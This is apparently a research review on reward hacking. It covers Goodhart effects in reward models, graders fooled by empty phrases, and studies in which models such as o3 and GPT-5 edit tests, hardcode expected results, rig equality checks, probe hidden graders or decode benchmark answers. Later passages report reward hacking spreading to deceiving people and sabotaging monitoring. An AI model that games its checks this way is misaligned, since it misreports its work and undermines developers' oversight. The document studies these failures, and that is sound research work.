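A test suite's mistakes are all the same size, since a false pass always earns one point. A reward model can overrate an output slightly or enormously. How quickly large errors become rare determines what happens as optimization gets stronger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the output's true value and X is the grader's error. An error is heavy-tailed if

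e^(tx) Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0,

which means that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. A normal distribution is light-tailed. Given that a normal variable is at least four standard deviations above its mean, the chance that it is at least five above is less than 1%. If the chance of exceeding x is instead 1/x³, then a value above four is also above five about half the time.

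*When is Goodhart catastrophic* shows that the effect of selecting outputs with a very high score U depends on the distributions of the true value V and the error X, which add up to U. If V and X are independent and both normally distributed, a very high score most likely comes from a fairly high value together with a fairly large error. Selecting for a higher U therefore still raises V, though by less than the score suggests. On average, each extra point of U raises V by the variance of V divided by the combined variance of V and X. If X has a much heavier tail than V, an extreme score most likely comes from one enormous error on an output of ordinary quality. A little selection still helps, but very strong selection returns V to its original average, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*,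 also proved that the effect of optimizing a measure depends critically on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal.

A KL penalty does not solve the problem for heavy-tailed errors. Suppose that under the base policy, the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1, which makes the average score 1.5. Scores above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. A new policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average to about 16.5, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base policy. Another policy could reach the same average by producing scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence. When the tail comes from errors and V is light-tailed, such a policy may be no more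 useful than the base policy.

With a light-tailed score, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain. If scores are normally distributed, 0.15 nats can raise their average by no more than 0.55 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true value V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true value of the best policy without limit. Under those conditions, it is right to optimize as hard as possible.

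The heavy-tailed theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. In the example above, the policy that diverges less from the base model relies on outputs with a base probability of 10^-18, which no training run would sample at that rate. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also note that a grader with a limited range of scores cannot cause this kind of failure, so the theorem does not apply to a pass-or-fail test suite. But capping a score can introduce a different error. For example, if a trading program's reward stops falling after a certain loss, the reward does not discourage even larger losses.

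Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models, a small one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores for random tokens were approximately normal, as were Starling's scores for the Llama text. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify, but could be light-tailed.

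Because sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, the researchers also used Starling's gradients to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best sequence they found would have a probability of about 10^-582 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.03 points of reward. Selecting high-scoring ordinary outputs would gain far more for the same divergence.

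This is good evidence that scores for ordinary text in one 2024 reward model were light-tailed, but weaker evidence about rare flaws. A flaw that occurs in one in a million samples would have less than a 2% chance of appearing among 16,000. The gradient search went further, but it covered very little of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

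The assumption that errors are independent of true value is less secure. A grader might judge very good and very bad outputs perfectly but make large random errors on mediocre ones, as often too high as too low. Its errors would be light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but the very highest scores would go mostly to mediocre outputs overrated by chance, so strong selection would end with average quality. Gao and colleagues measured a decline in true quality under heavy optimization. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because errors and quality are not independent, though they allow that those reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors.

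### Whether gradient descent behaves like sampling

All of these calculations treat optimization as choosing among samples. Scott Garrabrant said he often does the same, and sometimes treats "n bits of optimization" as equivalent to drawing 2^n points and keeping the best, so a million draws would be about 20 bits. But he doubted that this describes gradient descent and other local searches, which improve a candidate in small steps, and he asked how the two kinds of search compare under Goodhart's law.

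Garrabrant gives the example of designing a rocket. A designer could have an AI system optimize designs for written specifications, then sample designs until a person approves one. Alternatively, the system could optimize for both the specifications and approval by an accurate model of that person. Garrabrant suspected that the second method was worse, because a local search might find ways to win approval that have little to do with whether the rocket works.

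One proposed test compares two ways of finding points that score high on U, an imperfect proxy for a true function V. The first method draws points at random. The second draws points and then improves them by local search on U. The test compares only points with the same high value of U, so a difference in V cannot come from one method having reached a higher score. If the improved points have a lower V, local search exploits the proxy's errors more than sampling does.

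Two people ran a small version of this experiment using neural networks with three hidden layers of ten neurons each. They trained one network on 1,023 random points, so that it would vary enough to be hard to copy, and used it as the true function. The proxy was a network of the same design trained on only 50 of the true function's values. They drew a million points, moved each one 50 steps along the proxy's gradient, and compared the moved points with unmoved points that had nearly the same proxy score. Over ten repetitions, the moved points had a lower true value on average.

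The result reversed when they trained the proxy to match the true function's slopes instead of its values. The moved points then had better true values than random points with the same proxy score. As a check, they replaced the gradient steps with a simpler search that drew 100 random points and kept the one the proxy scored best. This gave the same true value as ordinary sampling at each proxy score, as expected.

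These results suggest that local search is more dangerous than random sampling when the proxy's slopes are wrong, even if its values are roughly right. One reply to Garrabrant made a similar point using US geography. Water from a random starting point is much more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower, because the Mississippi drains a much larger area. The chance that random sampling finds a flaw is proportional to the flaw's size, while the chance that local search finds it is proportional to the size of the region that slopes towards it. Local search can therefore find a tiny flaw easily if a wide region slopes towards it, but may have more trouble finding a larger flaw with no slope leading to it.

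The simulation followed the proxy's gradient directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning receives only grades, so it learns about the grader's gradient indirectly, by comparing the grades of sampled outputs.

In a comparison closer to real training, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n had broadly similar true scores at the same proxy score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and true score at first, but later reached a higher peak true score. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* took this as a reason to assume by default that training does about as well as selecting high-scoring outputs. That assumption is reasonable for a reward model that gives every output a number. It is less reliable for a rare cheat in a pass-or-fail test suite, because best-of-n has to find the cheat again for every task, while reinforcement learning can learn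 to repeat it after finding it a few times early in training.

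## Whether training finds graders' flaws

To find out how far training exploits a grader, an experimenter needs a second measure of quality that training never uses. If the grade rises while the second measure falls, the policy has moved towards outputs that the grader overrates. Human judgments are the natural choice, but they are expensive, so most researchers build an artificial setting in which they know the true score.

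### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. As they optimized language models against a proxy, the scores from the gold model rose at first and later fell.

They fitted one formula for each method of optimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R is

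best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The starting policy scores zero. The constant α determines the early gains, and β determines how soon the proxy's errors cancel them. The values of α and β depend on the method.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If true quality peaked at n = 1,000, it would take about 50 billion draws per prompt for the chosen answers to be no better than a single draw. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, all gains are lost at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Reinforcement learning also increases KL divergence much faster, so a long training run is more likely to reach that point than best-of-n selection is.

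Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula before they ran their largest selections, so it was not just fitted to results they already had. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

The researchers expected that most of the decline came from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Training on those grades then moves the policy toward the flaw step by step. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, other researchers have found a similar rise and fall when training a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

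The gold model is also a neural network, so the experiment misses any flaw the gold model shares with the proxy. The experiment also misses errors that human raters would make. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for policies that could do so.

### Larger policies and abrupt failures

Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. But the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, so the smaller policy exploited the reward model about as much as the larger one.

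*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that weaker policies often exploited flawed rewards less. It tested nine such rewards in four simulated tasks: driving in traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Depending on the task, the largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. With five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and with four of these it fell abruptly at a certain size.

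In one traffic simulation, neural networks controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short average commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

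The other four rewards did no such harm. One Riverraid reward favoured staying alive without shooting, while the true goal was the game score. Larger networks flew better, so they survived longer and scored more points. Another Riverraid reward gave too little weight to smooth movement. It did no harm when Pan and colleagues varied only network size, but the true reward fell when they trained for longer. So the number of harmless rewards depends on how the experimenters make a policy more capable.

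Some of the failures are also debatable. In the insulin task, larger networks protected the patient better but used more insulin. This counts as a failure only because the experimenters assumed that the patient's true goal was low cost.

The two studies probably reached different conclusions about weak policies because they made different comparisons. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence, and their larger policy moved less than the smaller one in the same number of training steps. Pan and colleagues compared trained networks without matching KL divergence. They also covered a far wider range of sizes, while Gao and colleagues tested only two, which differed by a factor of five.

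The exploits also required different skills. Both of Gao's policies were pretrained language models that could already write a longer answer. Pan's networks were much smaller, and some exploits needed better control than the smallest could learn. In the epidemic simulation, for instance, a large network imposed restrictions before hospitals showed signs of infection, while a smaller one acted later. Acting early kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low, but did political damage that the reward ignored. A policy's weakness can therefore protect a grader only from exploits that the policy lacks the skill to carry out.

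Pan's proxy rewards gave the wrong behaviour the highest score, so any sufficiently good optimizer would tend towards it. These flaws were not rare loopholes in otherwise accurate graders. In most cases the proxy still correlated strongly and positively with the true reward, so a developer who checked only that correlation would have had little warning.

### When the optimizer can calculate the best policy

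Pan's networks had to discover their exploits by trial and error. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, removed this obstacle by using environments small enough for an algorithm to calculate the best policy. For each environment, they randomly drew a true reward and an unrelated reward, then mixed them to make ten proxies of varying accuracy. They then gradually increased the optimization pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward ended below an earlier peak.

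So even an optimizer that misses nothing usually did not undo its own gains in true reward. But the policies in the other 80.7% of cases were not necessarily good, because a true reward that rises a little and then levels off does not count as a fall. The percentage also depends on how the researchers generated their random rewards, which may not resemble the graders that developers build.

The paper explains the reversals geometrically, but a simpler example shows the idea. A pupil has an hour for revision and spends 20 minutes each on idling, learning the subject and memorizing old exam papers. An hour of memorizing adds 3 points to his mark and is worth 1 to his teacher. An hour of learning adds 2 points and is worth 2 to the teacher. Idling adds nothing to his mark and is worth nothing to the teacher. At first, the quickest way to raise his mark is to replace idling with both kinds of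 work. When the idle time runs out, he is spending 24 minutes on learning and 36 on memorizing, and the hour's value to the teacher has risen from 1.0 to 1.4. From then on, he can raise his mark only by replacing learning with memorizing. If he memorizes for the whole hour, the value falls back to 1.0.

Karwowski and colleagues use this explanation to derive a rule for stopping early. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, and treat each reward as a direction in the space of these frequencies. A developer supplies an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its highest possible rate. With θ = 30°, for example, training stops once the proxy improves at less than half that rate. In the pupil's case, the angle is about 49°. The rule would stop him when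 his idle time runs out, because trading learning for memorizing raises his mark at only a third of the highest rate.

The rule guarantees that the true reward will not fall if it lies within the angle θ. In the experiments it prevented every fall, although the 2023 preprint of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* lists 320 missing results caused by numerical errors. But it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle would start to fall. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer underestimates the angle.

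### Flaws within easy reach

Training can find some flaws without a large network or an exact calculation. The audit by Lyu and colleagues found a judge that accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer to many mathematics problems. A year earlier, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) had found the same weakness because it ruined one of their training runs. Their judge, the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference solution. During the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, until they contained little more than "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step."

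On a set of general questions, the judge accepted the second phrase as a correct answer 70.5% of the time, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude 4.

The policy could find this flaw without planning, because many ordinary solutions begin with such a phrase and it only had to stop writing sooner than usual. The phrase also earned a reward on most questions, regardless of difficulty. A policy that honestly solves 40% of its problems would gain by switching to a phrase that passes 70% of the time, but one that solves 90% would lose. A weak policy can therefore gain more from a flaw like this than a strong policy can, the opposite of what Pan and colleagues usually found.

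To fix the flaw, Zhao and colleagues trained two new judges on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers. On the general questions, the new judges accepted the test phrases at most 0.2% of the time, even though the added examples included none of those phrases. On a harder set of questions, however, the larger judge still accepted some of the phrases about 5% of the time.

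A less crude grader can also have common flaws. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied AI judges that check medical and scientific answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. On answers from an ordinary language model, the weaker judge agreed with the majority of a reference panel 76–82% of the time, and the stronger judge 92%. When a policy trained against the weaker judge, the scores that judge gave rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. The stronger judge reduced the problem, but throughout training it still gave new credit for some criteria that the panel considered unmet.

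A reference panel can make mistakes too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoided this problem by using tasks where a program can calculate the true reward exactly, for both a decision and the reasons behind it. The study then degraded the grader in seven ways, each affecting one stage of the calculation. In every replication, training with one of the graders it calls optimistic ended with less true reward than training on the exact reward, and the loss was statistically significant in most replications. Another optimistic grader caused an even larger loss.

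For common flaws like these, the worst-case assumption was nearly correct. A developer could also have found most of them without that assumption, by checking a few hundred ordinary outputs or a short list of empty phrases.

### When cheating takes over a training run

The base rate of a flaw, p, would be a convenient warning if it also predicted when training will start to exploit the flaw. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tested this in *SimHack* by training language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems. Their 325 reinforcement-learning runs produced more than 19 million graded programs. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled programs cheated.

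The grader had one of two known flaws. In one setting, the prompt named a function, run_tests(), that would check the model's program, but did not show the function. The model could write its own run_tests(), and the grader gave full marks if the program passed it. In the other setting, the prompt showed the example tests, and a program could pass by storing their answers, much like the cheat in the sorting example.

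The initial rate of cheating did not determine when the onset came. Some policies that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the halfway point, while others that rarely cheated at first found the exploit and adopted it quickly. Even runs with the same starting policy and settings reached the onset at different times.

Cheating began earlier when the researchers drew more programs per problem, a number they varied from 16 to 64, since a larger sample is more likely to include a rare cheat. It also began earlier when easy problems came first, an order many developers use because it helps a model learn. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where correct programs are too rare to compete with cheats.

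Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of a correct program, a cheat and any other result for each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the onset in the larger one. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11% on average, compared with 24% for estimates from five real runs of the same training. They then used the simulator to choose four new orders for the problems, which delayed the onset in real training by an average of 97% compared with four standard orders.

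These runs probably make cheating look easier than it usually is, since a prompt that names the testing function comes close to suggesting that the model write one. The researchers also counted a correct program as a cheat if the model had added a test function that would also accept bad programs. Even if cheating usually starts later than it did in these runs, a longer run may still reach it.

### Flaws that training suppresses

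Training does not always amplify a grader's flaws. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites a study by Plesner and colleagues in which training with grader error rates of up to 20% gave performance within one point of training on correct grades. If such errors are random, no kind of wrong answer is rewarded more than another, so training has nothing to exploit. But the paper also cites a study by Zhang that used test suites with real gaps, and its results suggested that the base model had already been writing the same wrong programs as the trained model. Other studies found that training did amplify cheating. Moya and colleagues note that in some of these, the model had learned the cheat in earlier fine-tuning.

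Li and colleagues start from the best possible policy under a KL penalty, which keeps the original model's relative frequencies among outputs that get the same grade. If 3,000 of the original model's 10,000 programs sort correctly and one passes by cheating, this policy passes more often, but its correct programs still outnumber its cheats by 3,000 to one. Real training departs from this ideal because it changes the policy in small steps, and because each step alters parameters that the model uses for many tasks.

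The researchers measured this departure with a tiny language model that multiplied single-digit numbers. Each of the 64 problems had 100 possible answers, the two-digit strings, so the researchers could calculate the probability of every answer at every step. The grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. The researchers kept the number of grader errors constant but varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

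Suppose the grader accepts "77" for 7 × 8 and for no other problem. When the model writes "77" for another problem, the grader rejects it, and training makes "77" less likely. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, "77" also becomes less likely for 7 × 8, where the grader would accept it. If the grader accepts "77" for every problem, no rejections make it less likely.

The results fitted this account. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% when the grader accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, and 16% when it accepted the same one for all problems. When the researchers gave each problem a separate copy of the model, the share no longer depended on how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer.

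The 16% is uncertain, because the ten repetitions ranged from 2% to 56%. But when training took larger steps, it made the shared wrong answer much more likely in all ten repetitions and still suppressed the separate ones. With even larger steps, training amplified the separate wrong answers too, and accuracy collapsed. A flaw that works on only one problem is therefore safer than one that works everywhere, but only if the training steps are small enough.

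The mathematics gives a rough rule, under simplifying assumptions that the experiment did not fully meet. Training makes a wrong answer more common if that answer passes more often than the policy's answers do overall. For example, if 60% of the model's "77"s pass and its overall pass rate is 40%, training makes "77" more common. If the overall pass rate later rises to 80% while 60% of "77"s still pass, training makes "77" less common. A cheat can therefore spread early in training and fade once the policy has learned to solve most problems honestly.

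Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain why earlier studies disagreed. The gaps in Zhang's test suites were specific to each task, while in one of the studies that found amplification, the model edited the test file, which works on every task. They did not test this hypothesis on those models.

### How a rare cheat becomes common

Li and colleagues deliberately taught the model to give the wrong answers they planted, so those answers were not rare. In most of their experiments, they also calculated each training step from the probabilities of all possible answers, so training could not miss one. The experiments therefore show what happens to a cheat that training has already found.

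The sampling calculation is still the best guide to whether training will find a cheat that the base policy writes once in a million attempts. Deng and colleagues graded about 59,000 programs in an average run, so that run would probably have missed such a cheat. None of these experiments tested whether training would find a planted flaw that the base policy exploits so rarely, and a run that missed one would look like a run with an accurate grader.

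There is more evidence about cheats that are rare on most tasks but common on a few. Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to show how much a reward for cheating on one problem increased cheating on others. One of the three problems with the strongest effect was about colouring a grid, where a program returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else.

Among programs that passed only the example tests, ordinary wrong programs were more common at first than programs that stored the answers, but stored answers eventually dominated. This is probably because a wrong program passes only when its mistake happens not to affect the test results, while storing the answers works on any problem whose tests the model can see. The explanation agrees with Li and colleagues' finding about wrong answers that pass on many problems.

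These results show similar cheats spreading between similar problems. They are much weaker evidence that a policy rewarded for storing answers would go on to a different kind of exploit, such as altering its own training records. Training can also lead to a rare exploit on a single task if each step towards it earns more reward, as when a reward model gives higher scores to longer and longer answers. A pass-or-fail test suite without partial credit does not reward such intermediate steps.

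How widely a cheat works also affects which flaws are worth fixing. Li and colleagues made a grader accept one wrong answer on every problem, plus a different wrong answer unique to each problem. They compared removing the shared answer with removing all the separate ones. Both repairs eliminated the same number of grader errors, but removing the shared answer left the policy more accurate than the other repair did, by 8 percentage points at one training speed and 38 at a faster one. The grader's scores were nearly perfect in every case, so a developer watching only those scores would have had no reason to prefer either repair.

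## Whether trained models look for flaws themselves

The training experiments followed cheats that the policy already wrote occasionally, so they provide little evidence about a model that works out a new cheat in the middle of a task. Suppose such a model solves 80% of its tasks honestly, looks for a flaw only when it is stuck, and finds one in half of those cases. It will cheat on 10% of its tasks. But a developer who sampled only the tasks it can solve would see no cheating, and might conclude that the flaw's base rate is close to zero.

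### Telling a search from a habit

A model can cheat without searching for flaws. If training has rewarded it for storing the answers to the five lists that a grader uses to test sorting code, it may store answers wherever it sees example tests, without considering how anyone will score its work. It would be evidence of a search if the model cheated in a way that training never rewarded, reached the cheat by reasoning about how the grader works, turned to another flaw after the developer closed one, or kept cheating after the developer told it not to.

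None of these signs is conclusive. Only the developer can check what training rewarded, and even the developer cannot easily rule out that the model read about a trick during pretraining. A model's written reasoning may have little to do with why it acts as it does. A model that knows several tricks can try them one after another, so switching cheats is stronger evidence if the new cheat depends on details of the task. Cheating against instructions is the weakest sign, because a model with a strong habit of cheating would also disobey the instruction. It is stronger evidence if the model obeys the wording of the instruction and finds a cheat that the wording does not cover.

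### Requests not to cheat

In the 2025 report that described how o3 replaced an evaluation function, METR also tested whether instructions would stop such behaviour. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, reproduces the results for five prompts. With the original prompt, 80% of attempts involved reward hacking. The rate stayed at 80% when the prompt included a plain request not to cheat, and fell to 70% with a request not to reward hack. It was also 70% when METR said that researchers would use the script in work on Alzheimer's disease and asked for a solution without shortcuts. The rate rose to 95% when METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

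The rise is weak evidence that the request backfired. With 20 attempts per prompt, for example, 80% and 95% would mean 16 and 19 hacks, and chance could easily produce that difference. But ignorance of the rules cannot explain most of the cheating. The percentages are consistent with the model knowing that its solutions broke the rules, and also with it failing to recognize a familiar shortcut as cheating.

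### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured cheating more directly by setting tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, so every pass counted as cheating. They took 103 hard programming problems and 349 repairs to real software projects from existing benchmarks, and altered the tests to contradict the written task. In one version they changed a single expected result, so a test might require 3 where the correct answer is 2. In the other they kept the correct test and added a contradictory one, so the same input had to give both 2 and 3. They told the models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one.

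GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software repairs with a single changed result and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the contradictory repairs, o3 cheated 49% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 50%. But GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the programming problems with a single changed result. The models could also do more in the software repairs, where they had tools and could edit files, than in the programming problems, where they could only submit code and read the test results.

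The models cheated in four ways. They edited the tests, wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected result, kept a count of calls so that the same input could give different results, or returned objects that counted as equal to whatever the test compared them with. GPT-5 used such an object when a test required one value to equal two different strings. METR had seen o3 use the same trick, so OpenAI's models may have a set of known cheats that they use where they fit.

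One of o3's cheats is harder to explain that way. A test required two objects to be unequal, then compared their order, then required them to be equal. o3 wrote comparison code that switched to a looser definition of equality once the order check had run. This cheat depends on the sequence of checks in that test, so o3 must have worked out at least part of it from the test itself. o3 also described the cheat in a code comment, so it was not hiding it.

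GPT-5 and o3 each used all four methods on the contradictory repairs, and every method made up more than 14% of their cheats. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, which looks more like a single habit. Editing the tests also broke an explicit instruction, while the other methods complied with its wording.

Other changes to the instructions had large effects on the contradictory programming problems, where GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strict prompt that told it to stop and explain. o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The effect was much smaller on the software repairs, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Zhong and colleagues also let the models end the task and ask for human help by submitting a set phrase. With this option, GPT-5's rate on the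 contradictory repairs fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

These results may explain why METR's requests had so little effect. The requests told the model what not to do but, unlike the strict prompt and the help phrase, gave it no alternative. A model determined to get a passing grade would have no reason to take the alternatives those two offered, so most of GPT-5's cheating on these tasks probably came from a push to finish the task somehow. That push can still lead a model to search for flaws in the grader when the developer has given it no acceptable way to stop.

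### After a developer closes one route

Zhong and colleagues also tried protecting the tests. When they hid the tests, almost no model passed an impossible task, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable ones. When they let the models read the tests but undid any changes to them before scoring, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated much less. A model searching for any way to pass would have turned to one of the other three methods, and Claude Opus 4.1 apparently did so only some of the time. Models that already used those methods could keep using them.

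Newer models provide clearer cases of switching. Rogero reports that the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site that hosts code, and found their agents trying to get around the block with other commands. This doesn't show whether an agent looked for those commands within a single task or found one by chance and had training reinforce it.

A case from Anthropic is harder to attribute to training on a particular trick. Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions that require long web searches. In some runs it worked out which benchmark the questions came from, then looked for the encoded answers online and tried to decode them. Anthropic found that it succeeded in two runs and tried but failed in 16. The model had to take several steps in the right order, starting by inferring why someone was asking the question.

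Models may be more likely to cheat when tasks are difficult. According to Rogero, a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman found that some models that did not cheat on standard tasks did so on harder variants. Zhong and colleagues altered tasks to make them impossible, and found that models cheated more on those whose original versions were easy. This need not conflict with Thaman's finding, because none of the altered tasks could be solved honestly, so the difficulty of the original affected only how hard it was to understand the code well enough to cheat. Both findings fit the explanation that models cheat when honest work fails and they can see how to cheat.

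### Looking into the grader

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended on how it scored cheating. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, well beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

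METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. The numbers also don't show how often the model cheated, but they suggest which tasks it cheated on. Once METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the long tasks, so the model must have cheated on every attempt at them. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set of tools.

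How GPT-5.6 Sol cheated matters more here than how often. In some intermediate submissions, it included code meant to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In the first case, the model used submissions to learn about the grader before trying to satisfy it. A habit of storing visible answers would not produce this behavior, because the model could not see any answers. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and the prompts in its tools can affect how often a model cheats.

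OpenAI's earlier models also looked for their graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In tests designed to bring out the behaviour, these versions reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In one example, which the researchers chose because it was striking, a model added irrelevant text-processing code to its program because a hidden grading file checked for it.

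### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model cheats out of habit, its beliefs about the grader should make little difference to what it does. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research tested this by changing those beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

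The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but models may recognize that as a test. GPT-5.5 recognized it in one trial, and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer. The researchers also had to make the grader's preference conflict with someone else's. If a model learned only that graders like a certain style of code, it might adopt the style because it inferred that users like it too.

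The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a version of o3 from late in its reinforcement learning, the copy that believed the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

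For other comparisons the study used log-odds, which avoid understating changes near 0% or 100%. If r is how often a model does something when it believes the grader prefers it, and s is how often it does so when it believes the grader prefers the opposite, the gap is

ln(r/(1 − r)) − ln(s/(1 − s)).

For the promise, this gives about 4.2 in the late version and 0.75 in the early one, so the change of belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68 late in training and by about two earlier.

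A second experiment used choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in a program. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, as training went on, o3 increasingly chose the option the grader was said to favor over the one said to be favored by users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the researchers set those other authorities against one another, o3's choices changed comparatively little over training. This makes it unlikely that o3 had simply become more easily swayed by documents in general.

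The researchers checked their method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On a set of short programming tasks, each version sided with the authority it had learned to please. The researchers acknowledge that the invented documents might still favour one authority in a way they had not noticed.

This is the best evidence that a model's beliefs about its grader can control its behaviour, even when the model does not mention the grader. But the documents described what the grader favoured, so the model did not have to find out. The experiment therefore shows that o3 would probably use a flaw it knew about, but does not show that it would look for one. The experiment also does little to weaken Turner's claim that reward does not become a model's goal, because the grader in the promise test favoured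 completing the task.

Written reasoning can also understate how much a model attends to its grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in another model, Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This suggests that the representation was influencing its behaviour.

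### What rewarded cheating teaches

A model that learns to cheat in training may learn only that particular trick, or it may learn something more general. Højmark and colleagues compared the ordinary gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to reward hack. Changing the ordinary model's beliefs about the grader's preferences shifted its behaviour towards those preferences by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 for the reward-hacking model. Training on cheats had therefore made the model more responsive to its beliefs about a grader's preferences, including preferences unrelated to those cheats.

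Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* had reported a wider effect in November 2025. According to Rogero, it found that a model that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human ratings stopped this behaviour in casual conversations but not in more complex tasks. A model that had learned only a few tricks for passing tests would have had no reason to sabotage safety research.

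Anthropic then changed the training prompt to tell the model that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model could still earn reward by exploiting the grader's flaws, but it showed much less of the other bad behaviour. Rogero's explanation is that a model trained this way is rewarded only for following instructions, even if the instructions are dubious. Without the changed prompt, the model is rewarded for the same cheats when it has reason to think its developers do not want them.

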